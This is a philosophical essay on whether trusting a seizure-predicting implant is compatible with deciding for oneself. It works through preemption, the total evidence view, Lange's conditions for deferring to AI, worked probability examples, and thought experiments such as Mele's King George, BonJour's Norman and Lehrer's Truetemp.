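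A light on a belt doesn't alter anybody's emotions directly, but trust in it can sustain itself in a similar way. Suppose the driver stays at home and takes her medicine on every red day. She has few seizures, credits the light and follows it even more faithfully. At her yearly check-up she says, sincerely, that she trusts it completely, but her habit of obeying the light has produced much of her evidence. Her neurologist should want to know whether she has any other reason to trust it.

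### Where the grounds come from

Few patients can evaluate a seizure predictor themselves, so most of their grounds for trusting it must come from other people. Hardwig doubts that laypeople can assess these people well. He says a patient who asks the right questions may expose the more obvious quacks, but she would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm that a doctor is incompetent. She can and should ask a second doctor about the first, but she then depends on the second doctor as well.

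Such trust need not be blind. A patient may know that her neurologist trained for years, that he has no financial interest in the implant, and that he has told her unwelcome things before. These facts are evidence about him rather than about her brain, but Hardwig argued that such evidence can make a belief rational. Using it also takes some judgement. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* describes a character called the Codependent, who defers to others on nearly everything, including whom to defer to. The driver can accept her neurologist's assurance about the light without being like the Codependent, as long as she has her own reasons for trusting him.

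The view is harder to defend for people who cannot get evidence that a device is reliable. A second driver might buy a seizure-predicting headband after seeing an advertisement. The manufacturer keeps its test results secret, her doctor has never heard of the headband, and she has owned it for two days. It is as accurate as the first driver's implant. By Fricker's standards she trusts it blindly, and she can do little about that this morning except give its predictions less weight. If autonomy depends on well-founded trust, the manufacturer's secrecy alone has made it harder for her to decide autonomously.

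This conclusion seems right, though some will find it strange because the two women may reason in the same way and do the same thing. Someone who bases a decision on a source she has had no chance to assess is in a poorer position to govern herself, whether or not the source turns out to be good. The conclusion also means that patients depend on what companies and doctors disclose, as relational theorists would expect.

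### Trusting a device and trusting a person

The second driver needs evidence that the headband works. Zagzebski defends a default right to trust until something goes wrong, but only for trust in people. In *Epistemic Authority*, she argues that anyone who trusts her own faculties must, to be consistent, give some trust to others, because their faculties are like hers. The driver may therefore believe a stranger who tells her that the bridge is closed, but she can't use the same argument for the headband, because an algorithm that classifies electrical signals is not like her faculties in the relevant way.

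People, unlike devices, can also answer for what they say. On one account of testimony, a person who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth. The hearer may then challenge her, pass on other people's challenges to her, and blame her if she was careless. Kempt and colleagues point out that users cannot blame machines for mistakes, and that machines have no interests of their own and so are not trustworthy in the full sense. Partly for these reasons, they do not equate a machine's support with a person's.

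This does not clearly make the driver's decision any less her own. Philosophers have discussed the example of a dog that always senses its owner's seizures in advance. The dog can't explain itself, and it would be silly to blame it for a mistake. But if the owner has seen it succeed many times and lies down when it barks, few people would say the dog has made the decision for her; she relies on it as she might rely on a barometer.

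In one respect, a person may threaten autonomy more than a device does. Zagzebski accepts that the relationship between people adds something to authority, and says this helps explain why authority has so often seemed to conflict with autonomy. Obeying a person means submitting to that person. A patient may follow her neurologist partly because she is afraid of disappointing him, a pressure she would not feel from a light that shows a prediction.

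The chance to ask questions matters more, though its benefit to a patient is easy to exaggerate. Hardwig notes that only the expert can judge whether a layperson's objection is a good one, so the layperson may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to her. But the driver can also tell her neurologist or her sister relevant facts in conversation, which she cannot do with a device that records only brain activity.

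Hardwig also thinks laypeople are right to care about an expert's motives. Unlike his colleagues, they can't test his arguments, so they have to ask whether he is biased, lying or protecting someone. The driver can ask the same about the people behind the light. A company that fears lawsuits over missed seizures has a reason to make the light turn red too readily, and an insurer might have other reasons to influence the threshold. She can investigate these motives without understanding the algorithm, and she can hold people to account if she finds that they misled her.

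Even if she has done all this and has excellent grounds for trusting the light, Fricker and Zagzebski can explain only why she is entitled to believe that a seizure is likely. They have not yet shown that she decides for herself what to do about it. She might have investigated the implant thoroughly two years ago and now put down her keys every time she sees the red light, without considering where she was going. Her trust would still be well placed, but she would have stopped deciding whether the journey was worth the risk.

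## Whether a forecast should replace a person's own reasons or be weighed with them

On the third view, a person's autonomy depends on how the forecast enters her deliberation. The driver might accept the forecast and still think hard about the journey, or doubt the forecast because of something she knows herself. Which of these responses is reasonable depends on how a good forecast should affect the reasons a person already has. Philosophers have developed two accounts of this, mostly with human experts in mind. According to *preemption*, the expert's verdict replaces the person's own reasons on the question. According to the *total evidence view*, she should weigh the verdict together with those reasons.

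### Real and supposed authorities

Both accounts concern *epistemic authorities*, sources that are better placed than a person to judge some class of questions, or that she believes are. Christoph Jäger separates these two possibilities in his handbook chapter "Epistemic Authority". On a subjective account, a source is an authority for a person if she believes that it is substantially better placed than she is. On an objective account, it must actually be better placed, whatever she believes. Jäger prefers to combine the two, so that a recognised authority is a source that she correctly believes to be substantially better placed. A source that is right 80 per cent of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time, because its advantage is too small.

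A device is a subjective authority for anyone who believes it is superior, so even a worthless headband is one for a buyer who believes the advertisement. A device is an objective authority if it really is superior, as an excellent implant is even for a patient who ignores it. The subjective account helps explain why people defer, but deferring is a good way to reach the truth only if the device really is superior.

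Jäger's fullest definition also requires an authority to be able and prepared to help the person reach her goals. An implant is not prepared to do anything, but Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, finds it plausible that some AI systems already serve as authorities. Lange concludes that reliability and a better position matter more for an authority than beliefs or an intention to communicate. By this standard, a seizure implant can be an authority on whether a seizure is likely, but not on why, because its wearer learns nothing about her epilepsy from a colour.

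### The case for replacing one's reasons

Zagzebski defends preemption, the view that an authority's belief should become a person's only working reason on a question. The person still has other reasons but stops using them. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) recounts Zagzebski's example of a motorist who stops at a traffic light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against his hurry or the price of a ticket. But a seizure light gives a forecast, not an order, so a driver can let it replace her reasons for expecting a good day and still use her reasons for going out.

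The main argument for preemption is Raz's *track-record argument*. Suppose a man knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than he does on some range of questions. He makes up his own mind, then gives the authority's answer extra weight whenever they disagree. He makes mistakes only as often as the authority does when the extra weight changes his mind, but at his own higher rate when he still disagrees. So he would do better to adopt the authority's answer every time.

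Zagzebski adds evidence from experiments with a light that flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. People asked to predict the next flash tend to guess green about 75 per cent of the time, and are right about 62 per cent of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. The driver would make the same mistake as the people in these experiments if she sometimes let a meaningless feeling of being rested outweigh a red light.

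Lackey replies that a person could do as well as the rats without setting her own reasons aside. She could treat the authority's verdict as a reason so strong that it always outweighs hers. She could do even better by following the authority except when she knows it is wrong. Defenders of preemption can answer that this exception helps only if she can recognize the authority's mistakes, and that if she could do so reliably, she would be the better judge of those cases. This is a good answer if she merely feels sure, but it is less convincing if she has learned something the authority does not know.

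Lackey also worries about what happens to people who stop using their own evidence. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as a moral authority, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has plenty of evidence against this, but if his word has replaced that evidence, it is hard to see how the claim could even strike her as outrageous. If she later loses faith in him, she will have little evidence to rely on, because she saw no need to gather her own. A driver who stops keeping track of her doses because she has the light would be in a similar position if its battery failed.

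In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann tries to defend preemption against the problem of outrageous claims. He compares getting an expert's verdict to learning that a room is lit by red lamps. Objects in that room look red whatever their real colour, so their appearance is no longer evidence of it. In the same way, a layperson who has an expert's verdict can't use her own reasons from the expert's field, but she can still use her other reasons. For example, if a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, nobody needs medical training to see that this is more than one pill a second.

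Grundmann also warns that an outrageous claim may be true. Adding 12 metres to a rope fitted tightly around the equator would let it stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round. Most people expect the gap to be close to zero.

On Grundmann's version, the driver who notices a strange taste in her mouth and then sees a blue light should apparently disregard the taste, because it is evidence about seizures. But disregarding such evidence is a sign of decisional vulnerability. Grundmann could reply that experts have typically already considered whatever evidence a layperson has. The implant's forecast may likewise already reflect the taste if the taste comes from brain activity that the implant measures. Otherwise, the driver knows something relevant that the forecast doesn't reflect.

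### The case for weighing the verdict

Jäger retells a story about the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, he chose an altitude of 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński followed him. This was probably wise, but he had no sign that the instructor had considered his reasons. On the total evidence view, he should still have given those reasons some weight, even if the instructor's word outweighed them.

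According to Lackey, we should treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides and then reach their own verdict. A good adviser explains her view, listens to the other person's concerns and answers questions. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer when all she has is the diagnosis itself, passed on by a competent colleague without any details. Lackey thinks Matilda should not flatly assert the diagnosis, because she could not answer questions about it. A neurologist who merely passed on a red light would be in much the same position. The driver can weigh the light as evidence, but she needs somebody else to explain it, listen to her concerns and answer her questions.

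Katherine Dormandy, whom Jäger discusses, gives another argument for weighing. She argues that when a person has a good reason for a belief and then learns that an authority shares that belief, the two reasons together can support it better than the authority's word alone, so discarding one would be wasteful.

Preemptionists object that weighing an authority's verdict with one's own reasons can *double-count* evidence. If the authority reached her verdict partly because of some fact, a person who adds that fact to the verdict uses it twice. Jäger doubts the objection. He thinks the fact and the authority's reliance on it are different reasons, and he finds it hard to see why a person could not use both. They are different reasons, but we still need to know how much they add to each other, which we can work out for a device that forecasts probabilities.

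### Lange's four conditions

Lange uses the name *AI Preemptionism* for the view that an authoritative AI system's output should replace its user's own reasons. He understands its appeal, since some systems outperform experts in narrow fields and never get tired. But he rejects it because he thinks three familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system.

One objection to preemption, or letting an authority's judgment replace one's own reasons, is that the authority may have overlooked something a layperson knows. Lange thinks users are especially likely to miss such gaps with AI, because a system's good results and hidden reasoning can lead them to assume it has already accounted for everything. A second objection is that preemption can trap people in corrupt communities whose authorities they have learned to trust. AI systems can make this worse by shaping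 what people see, without the hesitation or incoherence that might lead people to doubt a human expert. A third is that preemption cuts people off from their own good reasons. A doctor who replaces her reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis gives up her grounds for a belief and gets no others she can understand.

The worry about corrupt communities applies better to systems that select what people read than to a seizure implant. Lange also overstates how confident AI systems have to look, since a device can display its uncertainty, as the white light did in the Australian study. The other two objections do apply to the driver. She may wrongly assume that the implant has registered everything she knows, and she cannot tell from the light's colour what the forecast is based on.

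Lange's alternative is that a user should defer by default to a system that she recognises as an authority, but withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

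Lange calls this a total evidence view. But when none of the conditions holds, the user defers, as a preemptionist would want. Grundmann could also accept most of the exceptions, because a layperson can notice bias or a disagreement between experts without using evidence from the experts' field. The two differ most clearly over the user's own evidence. Lange would let the driver reconsider the forecast because she missed a dose, while Grundmann would usually expect an authority to have considered the missed dose already.

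The driver can tell whether some of these conditions hold, even though she cannot check the forecast. If the manufacturer tested the implant only on adults with one kind of epilepsy, she can find this out from her neurologist and compare it with her own diagnosis, without knowing whether a seizure is coming today. But she may not notice a subtler change, such as an electrode that has shifted slightly.

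Recurring errors are harder to detect, because she often cannot tell a false alarm from a seizure that her medicine prevented. She therefore depends on tests that measure error rates in some other way. She can easily notice when her neurologist or a second device gives a different forecast from the light, but she may be unable to tell whether that source is about as reliable. On most mornings she will have no other source to consult.

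The condition about her own evidence is easier to apply in one respect, because she knows she missed a dose. But she may not know whether the device has already detected the effect of missing it. She can find out only if somebody tells her what the device measures, or if there are enough records of red days after missed doses.

So the driver could in principle recognise all four conditions without checking today's forecast, but she needs a lot of information about the device. Lange accepts that this is demanding, and he thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities, partly because users need a way to detect when these conditions hold. The closest are narrow medical imaging systems that have undergone rigorous clinical tests and let doctors question odd results.

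### A red light and a missed dose

To use invented figures, suppose that the driver has seizures on 4 per cent of days. The light turns red on 90 per cent of those days and on 5 per cent of the others. Over 1,000 days, this gives:

| | Seizure | No seizure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Blue light | 4 | 912 | 916 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

She has a seizure on 36 of the 84 red days, so a red light means that the chance of a seizure is about 43 per cent. Most of the warnings are false alarms because days without seizures are much more common. If she hears that the device catches 90 per cent of seizures, she may mistakenly think that a red light makes a seizure 90 per cent likely.

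The figures also raise a difficulty for the track-record argument. If we treat red as a prediction that she will have a seizure and blue as a prediction that she won't, the device is right on 948 days, while someone who never expected a seizure would be right on 960. If she cared only about the number of correct answers, she would do better to ignore the device. But the light is very useful to her because it separates days with a risk of 43 per cent from days with a risk of less than half a per cent. So if she defers to the device, she should adopt the probability rather than a yes-or-no prediction.

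Now suppose she sees a red light and remembers that she missed a dose last night. For her, a missed dose doubles the *odds* of a seizure, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds on a red day are 36 to 48, or 3 to 4. Doubling them gives 6 to 4, which is a 60 per cent chance.

The answer of 60 per cent is right if the device has not already registered the effect of the missed dose. But the missed dose may have changed her brain activity and so caused the red light. If the warning already reflects the whole effect, the chance is still about 43 per cent, and 60 per cent counts the same evidence twice. If the warning reflects only part of the effect, the chance is somewhere in between. Even if the device measured the whole effect, knowing about the missed dose could still improve her estimate, because a single shade of red does not show how far the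 reading was above the warning level.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) describes a case in which he trusts his local weather forecaster, who puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent, but he has been seeding the clouds without her knowledge. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5 per cent or ignore her. In symbols, his probability for rain should be P′(H | X), where P′ stands for the forecaster's probabilities, H for rain and X for his extra information.

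Elga's rule explains both answers about the missed dose. If the device lacks the information, the driver should add it and arrive at 60 per cent. If the forecast already reflects it, she should leave the forecast unchanged. The preemptionists are therefore right that double-counting is a mistake, but it doesn't follow that she never needs her own evidence. The missed dose is worth remembering even when it adds nothing to the forecast, because she may learn at breakfast that the implant has failed. She would then have to start from her usual risk of 4 per cent, which the missed dose raises to nearly 8 per cent.

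Elga also thinks it is rarely reasonable to defer completely, partly because people can be wrong about who is a good adviser. Suppose the driver thinks there is a one in ten chance that the implant is faulty and its red light means nothing. Her probability should then be 0.9 × 43 + 0.1 × 4, or about 39 per cent. Strictly speaking, this supports the total evidence view, since her own estimate of her usual risk, 4 per cent, now plays a part. But the difference between 39 and 43 per cent matters little unless her decision is very close.

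### From the probability to the decision

Suppose two women with this implant see a red light, and neither has missed a dose. One had planned an ordinary walk on the coast, and the other is due at her daughter's outdoor wedding. For each, a seizure away from home would be a loss of 10. Staying at home would fully avert this loss, perhaps because someone there can look after her, but it would also mean a loss of 1 for the walker and 6 for the mother.

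If p is the probability of a seizure, going out has an expected loss of p × 10. Staying at home has a sure loss, which is 1 for the walker and 6 for the mother. Staying is worthwhile when p is greater than that sure loss divided by 10, so the threshold is 10 per cent for the walker and 60 per cent for the mother. Since p is about 43 per cent, the walker should stay at home and the mother should go to the wedding. The mother's expected loss from going is about 4.3, which is less than the 6 she would lose by missing it.

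If both had missed a dose, the walker would not need to know whether the device had registered it, because she should stay at home either way. That information would matter to someone whose threshold was between 43 and 60 per cent. At a risk of 60 per cent, the mother's two options would be equally good.

The rule changes if the precaution is less effective. If staying at home averted only half the loss, the walker's threshold would rise to 20 per cent. The mother would have no reason to stay even if a seizure were certain, because she would give up 6 to save 5.

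If the light were replaced with a device that displays only the words "stay home", its designers would have to choose a risk threshold for giving this advice. A threshold of 10 per cent would suit the walker but not the mother. She could not correct for this by thinking harder about what the wedding means to her, because she would not know whether her risk was 11 per cent or 90 per cent. The designers would have decided for her how much risk is acceptable, using values that are not her own.

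A red light leaves more of the decision to the mother, but somebody chose the level of risk that turns it red. She should go out on both red and blue days, so the light doesn't change what she does. If the device showed percentages, she might see that the risk was 80 per cent on some red days, which would give her a reason to stay.

The example supports much of a mixed position, in which people defer to the device about the facts but decide for themselves what is at stake. Strict preemption goes too far, because deferring about the probability is a good rule only for someone who knows nothing relevant that the device has missed.

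Facts and stakes are also harder to separate than they appear in the arithmetic. How bad a seizure would be depends partly on facts, such as whether anyone would be there to help, and a doctor may know more about these than the patient. If the mother had to drive to the wedding, other people could be hurt, and she would not be entitled to decide for herself how much their safety mattered.

The arguments between preemptionists and their critics are also mostly about how to form accurate beliefs, and a person can govern herself while holding an inaccurate one. A woman who adopts the figure of 43 per cent without weighing her own reasons can still be autonomous, as long as she would reconsider it if she learned that the implant was faulty or had missed something important. The walker may have decided years ago to stay at home on red days because most of her walks can wait. She can follow that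 rule without much thought and still be deciding for herself, provided she would think again if the light were red on the morning of a wedding.

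## Thought experiments about people who cannot reach the facts

The walker who follows a rule about red days can still be deciding for herself, because she would think again if she had a reason to. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, takes a similar view of values. A person can leave hers on "auto pilot" for long stretches, provided she would review them if disturbing evidence appeared and could give them up if she judged that best. But the evidence may never reach her, however willing she is to use it. Philosophers have imagined several people who are cut off from the facts in this way, and others who receive the truth but have no sign that it is true.

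### A king and his advisers

Alfred Mele's King George wants above all to do what is best for his kingdom. He knows what is happening there only through his staff, who inform him before he makes laws and report afterwards on how the laws have worked, and he revises the laws based on those reports. But the staff want to enrich themselves at the people's expense. Because they know what the king cares about, they can work out which falsehoods to tell him to get him to do what suits them, and they tell him those. Weimer quotes the case from Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, in which Mele concludes that George is plainly not ruling autonomously.

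The case supports the book's larger argument that even a person with ideal self-control may fall short of autonomy. Information Philosopher's *Alfred Mele’s Modest Libertarianism* quotes Mele's own summary of this argument. George could have ideal self-control. He might read every report, resist every temptation and always do what he judges best, and his staff would still get the laws they wanted.

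In Mele's account, a deliberate action is autonomous if it comes directly from an intention that the person formed autonomously. The intention must come from her judgement about what is best, and the judgement from deliberation she conducted autonomously. Deliberation can fail to be autonomous in three ways. The person's values may not be her own, perhaps because someone implanted them. She may lack the skills and habits that reliable thinking requires, for example if she looks only for evidence that confirms her beliefs. Or she may be *informationally cut off*, as George is, even though his love of his kingdom is his own and there is nothing wrong with his reasoning.

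According to Mele, a person is informationally cut off in some part of her life if she has no control over whether she achieves her aims there because she lacks information. She has no such control if she needs a plan to achieve an aim intentionally but cannot make one that would work better than luck, even if she carried it out perfectly.

We can apply this condition to the driver with the invented figures from the missed-dose example. She has seizures on 40 days in 1,000, and the light is red on 84 days, including 36 of those 40. If she stays at home whenever it is red, she goes out on 916 days and has a seizure on 4 of them. Now suppose the implant is broken and turns the light red on 84 days at random. Only about 3 of those days will include a seizure, so she will have one on about 37 of the days when she goes out. Her plan does no better than luck with the broken implant but far better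 with the working one, even though she cannot check any of the warnings in advance.

So a driver is not informationally cut off merely because she cannot verify today's warning. Even the broken implant would not cut her off from all her aims, because she could be sure to avoid a seizure at the wheel by never driving. George has no such safe policy, because his people may starve if he stops making laws until he knows more.

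### False beliefs and failed plans

Weimer objects that Mele confuses directing one's life with succeeding in it. He imagines a fourteenth-century alchemist who wants to turn lead into gold. The alchemist gathers the information available to him, reasons carefully and carries out his experiments. Let us assume that quantum mechanics gives him a minute chance of success. Given what people knew at the time, he could not devise a plan that would improve that chance, so on Mele's condition he is not autonomous in his alchemy. Weimer finds this hard to accept, because the alchemist chose his goal and worked out for himself how to pursue it.

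Weimer would require only that a person have access to information she could use to form a plan that she rationally considers promising and feasible. His standard of rationality is low, though a man who walks into the Atlantic Ocean to rent a film fails it. George meets this requirement, and Weimer concludes that he is capable of ruling autonomously.

The alchemist is a convincing example, but he differs from the king because nobody kept him ignorant to make him do something. George's advisers decide which laws they want and then choose the reports that will lead him to pass them. If he introduces a tax they had already chosen, it seems odd to say that he is governing himself just because the tax looked promising to him.

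Suzy Killmister argued in 2013 that false beliefs can remove autonomy even when there is no deceiver. Most theories of autonomy focus on how well a person reflects on what she is going to do. Killmister points out that she may be mistaken about this, and that better reflection won't help her then. An autonomous action has to be connected in the right way to the motive behind it, but it does not have to succeed. In one of Killmister's examples, Jill tries to kill Jack by hitting him with a crowbar, and fails. Jill still acted autonomously, because her failure was not due to poor information.

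To decide whether poor information explains a person's failure, some bioethicists ask whether the person could easily have succeeded while holding the same beliefs. Jill could have, if Jack had been standing a little closer. A thirsty woman who drinks contaminated water from her kitchen tap, thinking it is clean, could not have quenched her thirst safely while she believed that. But the result depends on what we hold fixed, because the same woman succeeds if we imagine a day when the water was clean. The driver with a broken implant raises the same difficulty, since her plan would have worked if the implant had not failed.

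This debate affects the driver less than one might expect. Suppose she stays at home on a red day when no seizure was coming. If she took the red light to mean a 43 per cent chance of a seizure, she need not have believed anything false, just as a gambler who knows the odds can lose a bet without having held a false belief. She has a false belief only if she took the warning for a certainty or was wrong about how well the implant works. So if false beliefs threaten her autonomy, the relevant ones are about the device.

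Correcting those beliefs may not be enough. Killmister (2015), in *Autonomy Under Epistemic Limitations*, observes that people who have learned the truth can still be moved by contrary beliefs and attitudes they cannot get rid of. The driver's neurologist might show her that the implant stopped working in March, and she might still be too frightened to drive when she sees the red light.

### Monstrous raccoons and three doctors

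Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, denies that false beliefs reduce a person's autonomy. He describes Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knew American animals only from Disney cartoons and thought raccoons were about the size of chipmunks. When Seamus first saw ordinary raccoons in America, he called the police to report monstrous ones. Taylor argues that whether Seamus directed himself to make the call must depend on facts about Seamus, not on the fact about raccoons that made his belief false.

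Taylor also argues that the opposing view makes autonomy far too rare. Someone might pay for a brand-name medicine because he doesn't know that his insurance covers a chemically identical one. If this ignorance were enough to reduce his autonomy, most people would be less than fully autonomous in most of their choices, because there is usually a better option they haven't heard of.

An example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty supports the other side. Candace asks Courtney to store a pair of antique skis that belonged to Stalin, and Courtney is unwilling to store anything a dictator has owned. In one version, Candace knows Stalin owned the skis and keeps quiet so that Courtney will agree. In another, neither of them knows. Courtney thinks and says exactly the same things in both versions. If the deception makes her decision less autonomous, it seems innocent ignorance must do so too.

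Taylor replies that other people's intentions can matter even when the person's own thoughts are the same. He imagines three doctors, each with a patient who needs treatment for high blood pressure but refuses any drug with sexual side effects. Each doctor prescribes a drug that has them. The first doctor knows this and lies, because she has decided that her patient should take it. The second believes the drug has no such effects. The third hands over somebody else's incomplete list of side effects and is too lazy to correct it, but she doesn't care what her patient decides. If the patients asked directly, the first doctor would lie and the third would tell the truth. All three patients have the same false belief, but Taylor thinks only the first doctor has taken over her patient's decision, because only she set out to control it and succeeded.

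Taylor's example of the doctors suggests a second version of King George, whose advisers are honest but so bad at counting grain and people that their reports are as wrong as before. Mele's condition does not mention motives, so this George is as cut off as the first. But nobody is using him to pass laws of their own. Neither king can do his kingdom much good, which is a loss of practical autonomy. The deceived king has also lost decisional autonomy, because other people settle what he will decide. This distinction seems more accurate than saying that both kings rule autonomously or that neither does.

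Some people will still feel that the misinformed king is not really ruling. Taylor's account of consent may explain why. He describes a woman who believes that nobody should ever intentionally break human skin. She agrees to a lung biopsy because she thinks it involves only a tube down her throat, and she wakes to find that the surgeon has cut her. Taylor says she was autonomous when she tried to give her consent, but she did not consent to being cut. Similarly, the misinformed king decided to pass his laws but never agreed to their actual effects.

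Deceiving someone probably doesn't always take away their autonomy either. In *False Beliefs and the Epistemic Conditions for Autonomy*, Jovchevski argues that an action is autonomous only if the agent's beliefs meet some conditions, but asks whether manipulating someone into a false belief always makes the resulting action non-autonomous. If George's advisers lied to him only about the price of candles, he could still govern his kingdom in other matters.

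*Autonomy and Orthonomy* notes that most current theories allow autonomous people to have false beliefs, but argues that autonomy still depends on responding to reasons. Being responsive achieves little for George, because someone else selects what he responds to. He would repeal a law at once if he learned that it was hurting people, but he never gets the evidence. Pat, the grandfather who thinks that children flourish only if their parents are married, differs from George in that he has the evidence in front of him but cannot use it.

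The advisers exploit a kind of trust that Niker and colleagues call *pre-authorization*, in which people let certain sources influence them with less scrutiny than others receive. This usually happens gradually and without their noticing, as when friends come to take each other's advice. In Niker and colleagues' studies, which used short imagined scenarios, people objected less to an influence if it came from someone who shared their worldview, even after allowing for how familiar the source was. Pre-authorization saves time, but it also lets a dishonest source influence people more easily. Niker and colleagues therefore distinguish being autonomous from feeling autonomous, and George presumably feels that he is in charge.

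### Norman and Mr Truetemp

George hears falsehoods from people he trusts. Philosophers who study knowledge have been more interested in the reverse case, in which someone gets the truth from a source he has no reason to trust.

Laurence BonJour imagines a man named Norman, whose clairvoyance is completely reliable on certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. Norman has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance, or about whether he has it himself. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, though he has no evidence about this either.

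BonJour published the case in 1980 as an argument against *externalism*, the view that a belief can be justified by facts the believer is unaware of, such as the reliability of the process that produced it. *Internalists* think that whatever justifies a belief must in some way be available to the person who holds it. An externalist who cares only about reliability has to say that Norman is justified. BonJour thinks he is not, because as far as Norman can tell, it would be an accident if his belief were true. The university lecture notes *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's* quote his complaint that people like this are "thoroughly irresponsible" in what they accept.

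BonJour presents easier cases before Norman's. Samantha believes she is clairvoyant, though she has no reason to. Like Norman, she comes to believe that the President is in New York, and she keeps believing it despite news reports and apparently live pictures that place him in Washington. The reports are an official hoax to protect him from an assassin, and Samantha's power is reliable, so she is right. But she has trusted a feeling over strong evidence. The driver does much the same if she trusts a blue light despite the strange taste in her mouth. Norman is harder to criticise because he has no contrary evidence to dismiss.

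In a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, an experimental surgeon has implanted a device in Mr Truetemp's head. It consists of a tiny, accurate thermometer, with a sensor on his scalp, and a computer that makes him think of the temperature. *Mr. True-Temp* (2006), a blog post, reproduces Lehrer's description of the device, which he calls a *tempucomp*. Truetemp doesn't know that he has it. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he never checks a thermometer. The device also makes him accept the thoughts without reflection. When he thinks correctly that it is 104 degrees, Lehrer denies that he knows this, because he has no idea that his information is correct.

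One externalist reply comes from Zalabardo, who argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour relies on a highly questionable idea of what it means to believe responsibly. A small child, for example, may believe that there is a cat on the bed because she sees it. She has never considered whether her eyes are reliable, but few people would call her irresponsible.

Other externalists accept that Norman and Truetemp are not justified, and try to explain why in externalist terms. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) appeals to *higher-order defeat*, where something about how a belief arose removes its justification. A person whose mind is working properly would be suspicious of a belief that came from nowhere. The child has no cause for suspicion, because seeing a cat is an ordinary way to learn about one. Alvin Goldman and Alvin Plantinga have also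 pointed out that it is hard to imagine a Norman with no reason to doubt that he is clairvoyant, since most adults have many reasons to doubt that they are.

In *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, Beebe thinks that Lehrer leaves out too much about Truetemp, so readers fill in the gaps with mistaken assumptions. Beebe turns to empirical studies of actual subjects for a better picture. It would matter how long Truetemp has had the device. After ten years of putting on a coat when he thinks it is cold, and being glad of it outside, he would have a good deal of evidence that his thoughts about the temperature are right.

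The driver is usually better placed than either man, because she knows that she has an implant and what its light means. To put her in Norman's position, we would have to remove the light, erase her memory of the operation, and have the implant give her a sudden conviction that she was going to have a seizure.

### From knowledge to autonomy

Even if the internalists are right that neither Norman nor Truetemp knows what he thinks he knows, that doesn't settle whether they govern themselves when they act on their beliefs. People often have to act without knowledge, and they can do so autonomously if they take account of what they don't know.

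BonJour connects his own case to action by imagining that Norman also believes, on good but inconclusive ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. Norman has to bet a large sum, or perhaps somebody's life, on where one of the two men is. BonJour thinks Norman would be more reasonable to bet on the Attorney General, even though Norman's belief about the President comes from the more reliable source.

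That seems right, but an unreasonable bet can still be a person's own decision. Whether Norman governs himself depends more on how he treats his belief. He might notice that he can't say why he believes it, and risk a dollar on it out of curiosity. He would then be acting sensibly on a hunch, and the decision would be his own. If he staked his life on it and could not consider that he might be wrong, he would resemble Pat, even though his clairvoyance is accurate.

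Truetemp is in a worse position than Norman because the tempucomp both makes him think that it is 104 degrees and makes him accept the thought. This problem has little to do with knowledge, since an externalist can say that he knows the temperature and still admit that he had no part in deciding whether to believe it. According to Mele, a value is not authentically a person's own if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her ability to assess and revise her attitudes, and if she is now practically unable to get rid of it. If we extend this condition to beliefs, Truetemp's belief may well not be authentically his own, depending on how strongly the device controls him.

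Truetemp's case also challenges the claim that only other agents can undermine decisional autonomy. A surgeon installed the tempucomp, but nobody controls its readings or wants Truetemp to do anything in particular. If a harmless growth in his brain had the same effects by chance, he would have just as little say over what he believed. He still has some decisional autonomy, however. If he cancels a run because he thinks it is 104 degrees, he has judged for himself that running in such heat is a bad idea.

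Writers on predictive devices use a different kind of example, a dog that always senses its owner's seizures in advance, to show that an epistemic authority need not be an expert, so an implant can be one too. Because their account of authority is subjective, the dog would qualify even if it were often wrong, as long as its owner believed in it.

The record matters much more for the owner's autonomy. Unlike Norman, she can say why she trusts the dog, and she would notice and might change her mind if it barked on five days when nothing happened. Internalists and externalists can agree about her, since the dog is reliable and she has evidence that it is. She still cannot check whether today's bark is correct before she has to lie down.

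### Four features compared

These cases differ in whether the report is true, whether the person knows its source is reliable, whether another source is available, and whether someone else controls the source. None of the reports is about the person's own choice, unlike the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

| Case | Is the report true? | Does the person know the source is reliable? | Is there another source? | Does someone else control the source? |
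|---|---|---|---|---|
| King George | No | No, he wrongly trusts it | No | Yes, his staff |
| Norman | Yes | No | Yes, such as the news | No |
| Mr Truetemp | Yes | No | Yes, a thermometer | A surgeon installed it, but nobody steers it |
| The dog's owner | Yes | Yes, from its record | Not in time | No |
| The driver | Usually, if she reads it as a probability | Yes, if she has good evidence | Not in time | Not normally |

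The dog's owner seems to govern herself and George seems not to, but they differ in three of the four respects, so comparing them cannot by itself show which of these differences matters. Changing the driving case one feature at a time is more useful.

We can start with a driver who has a working implant that warns her of seizures with a red light. She has compared many of its warnings with what followed. She has no time for a second opinion, and nobody interferes with the light. When it is red, she accepts that a seizure is fairly likely, considers how much the journey matters, and makes her own decision to stay at home.

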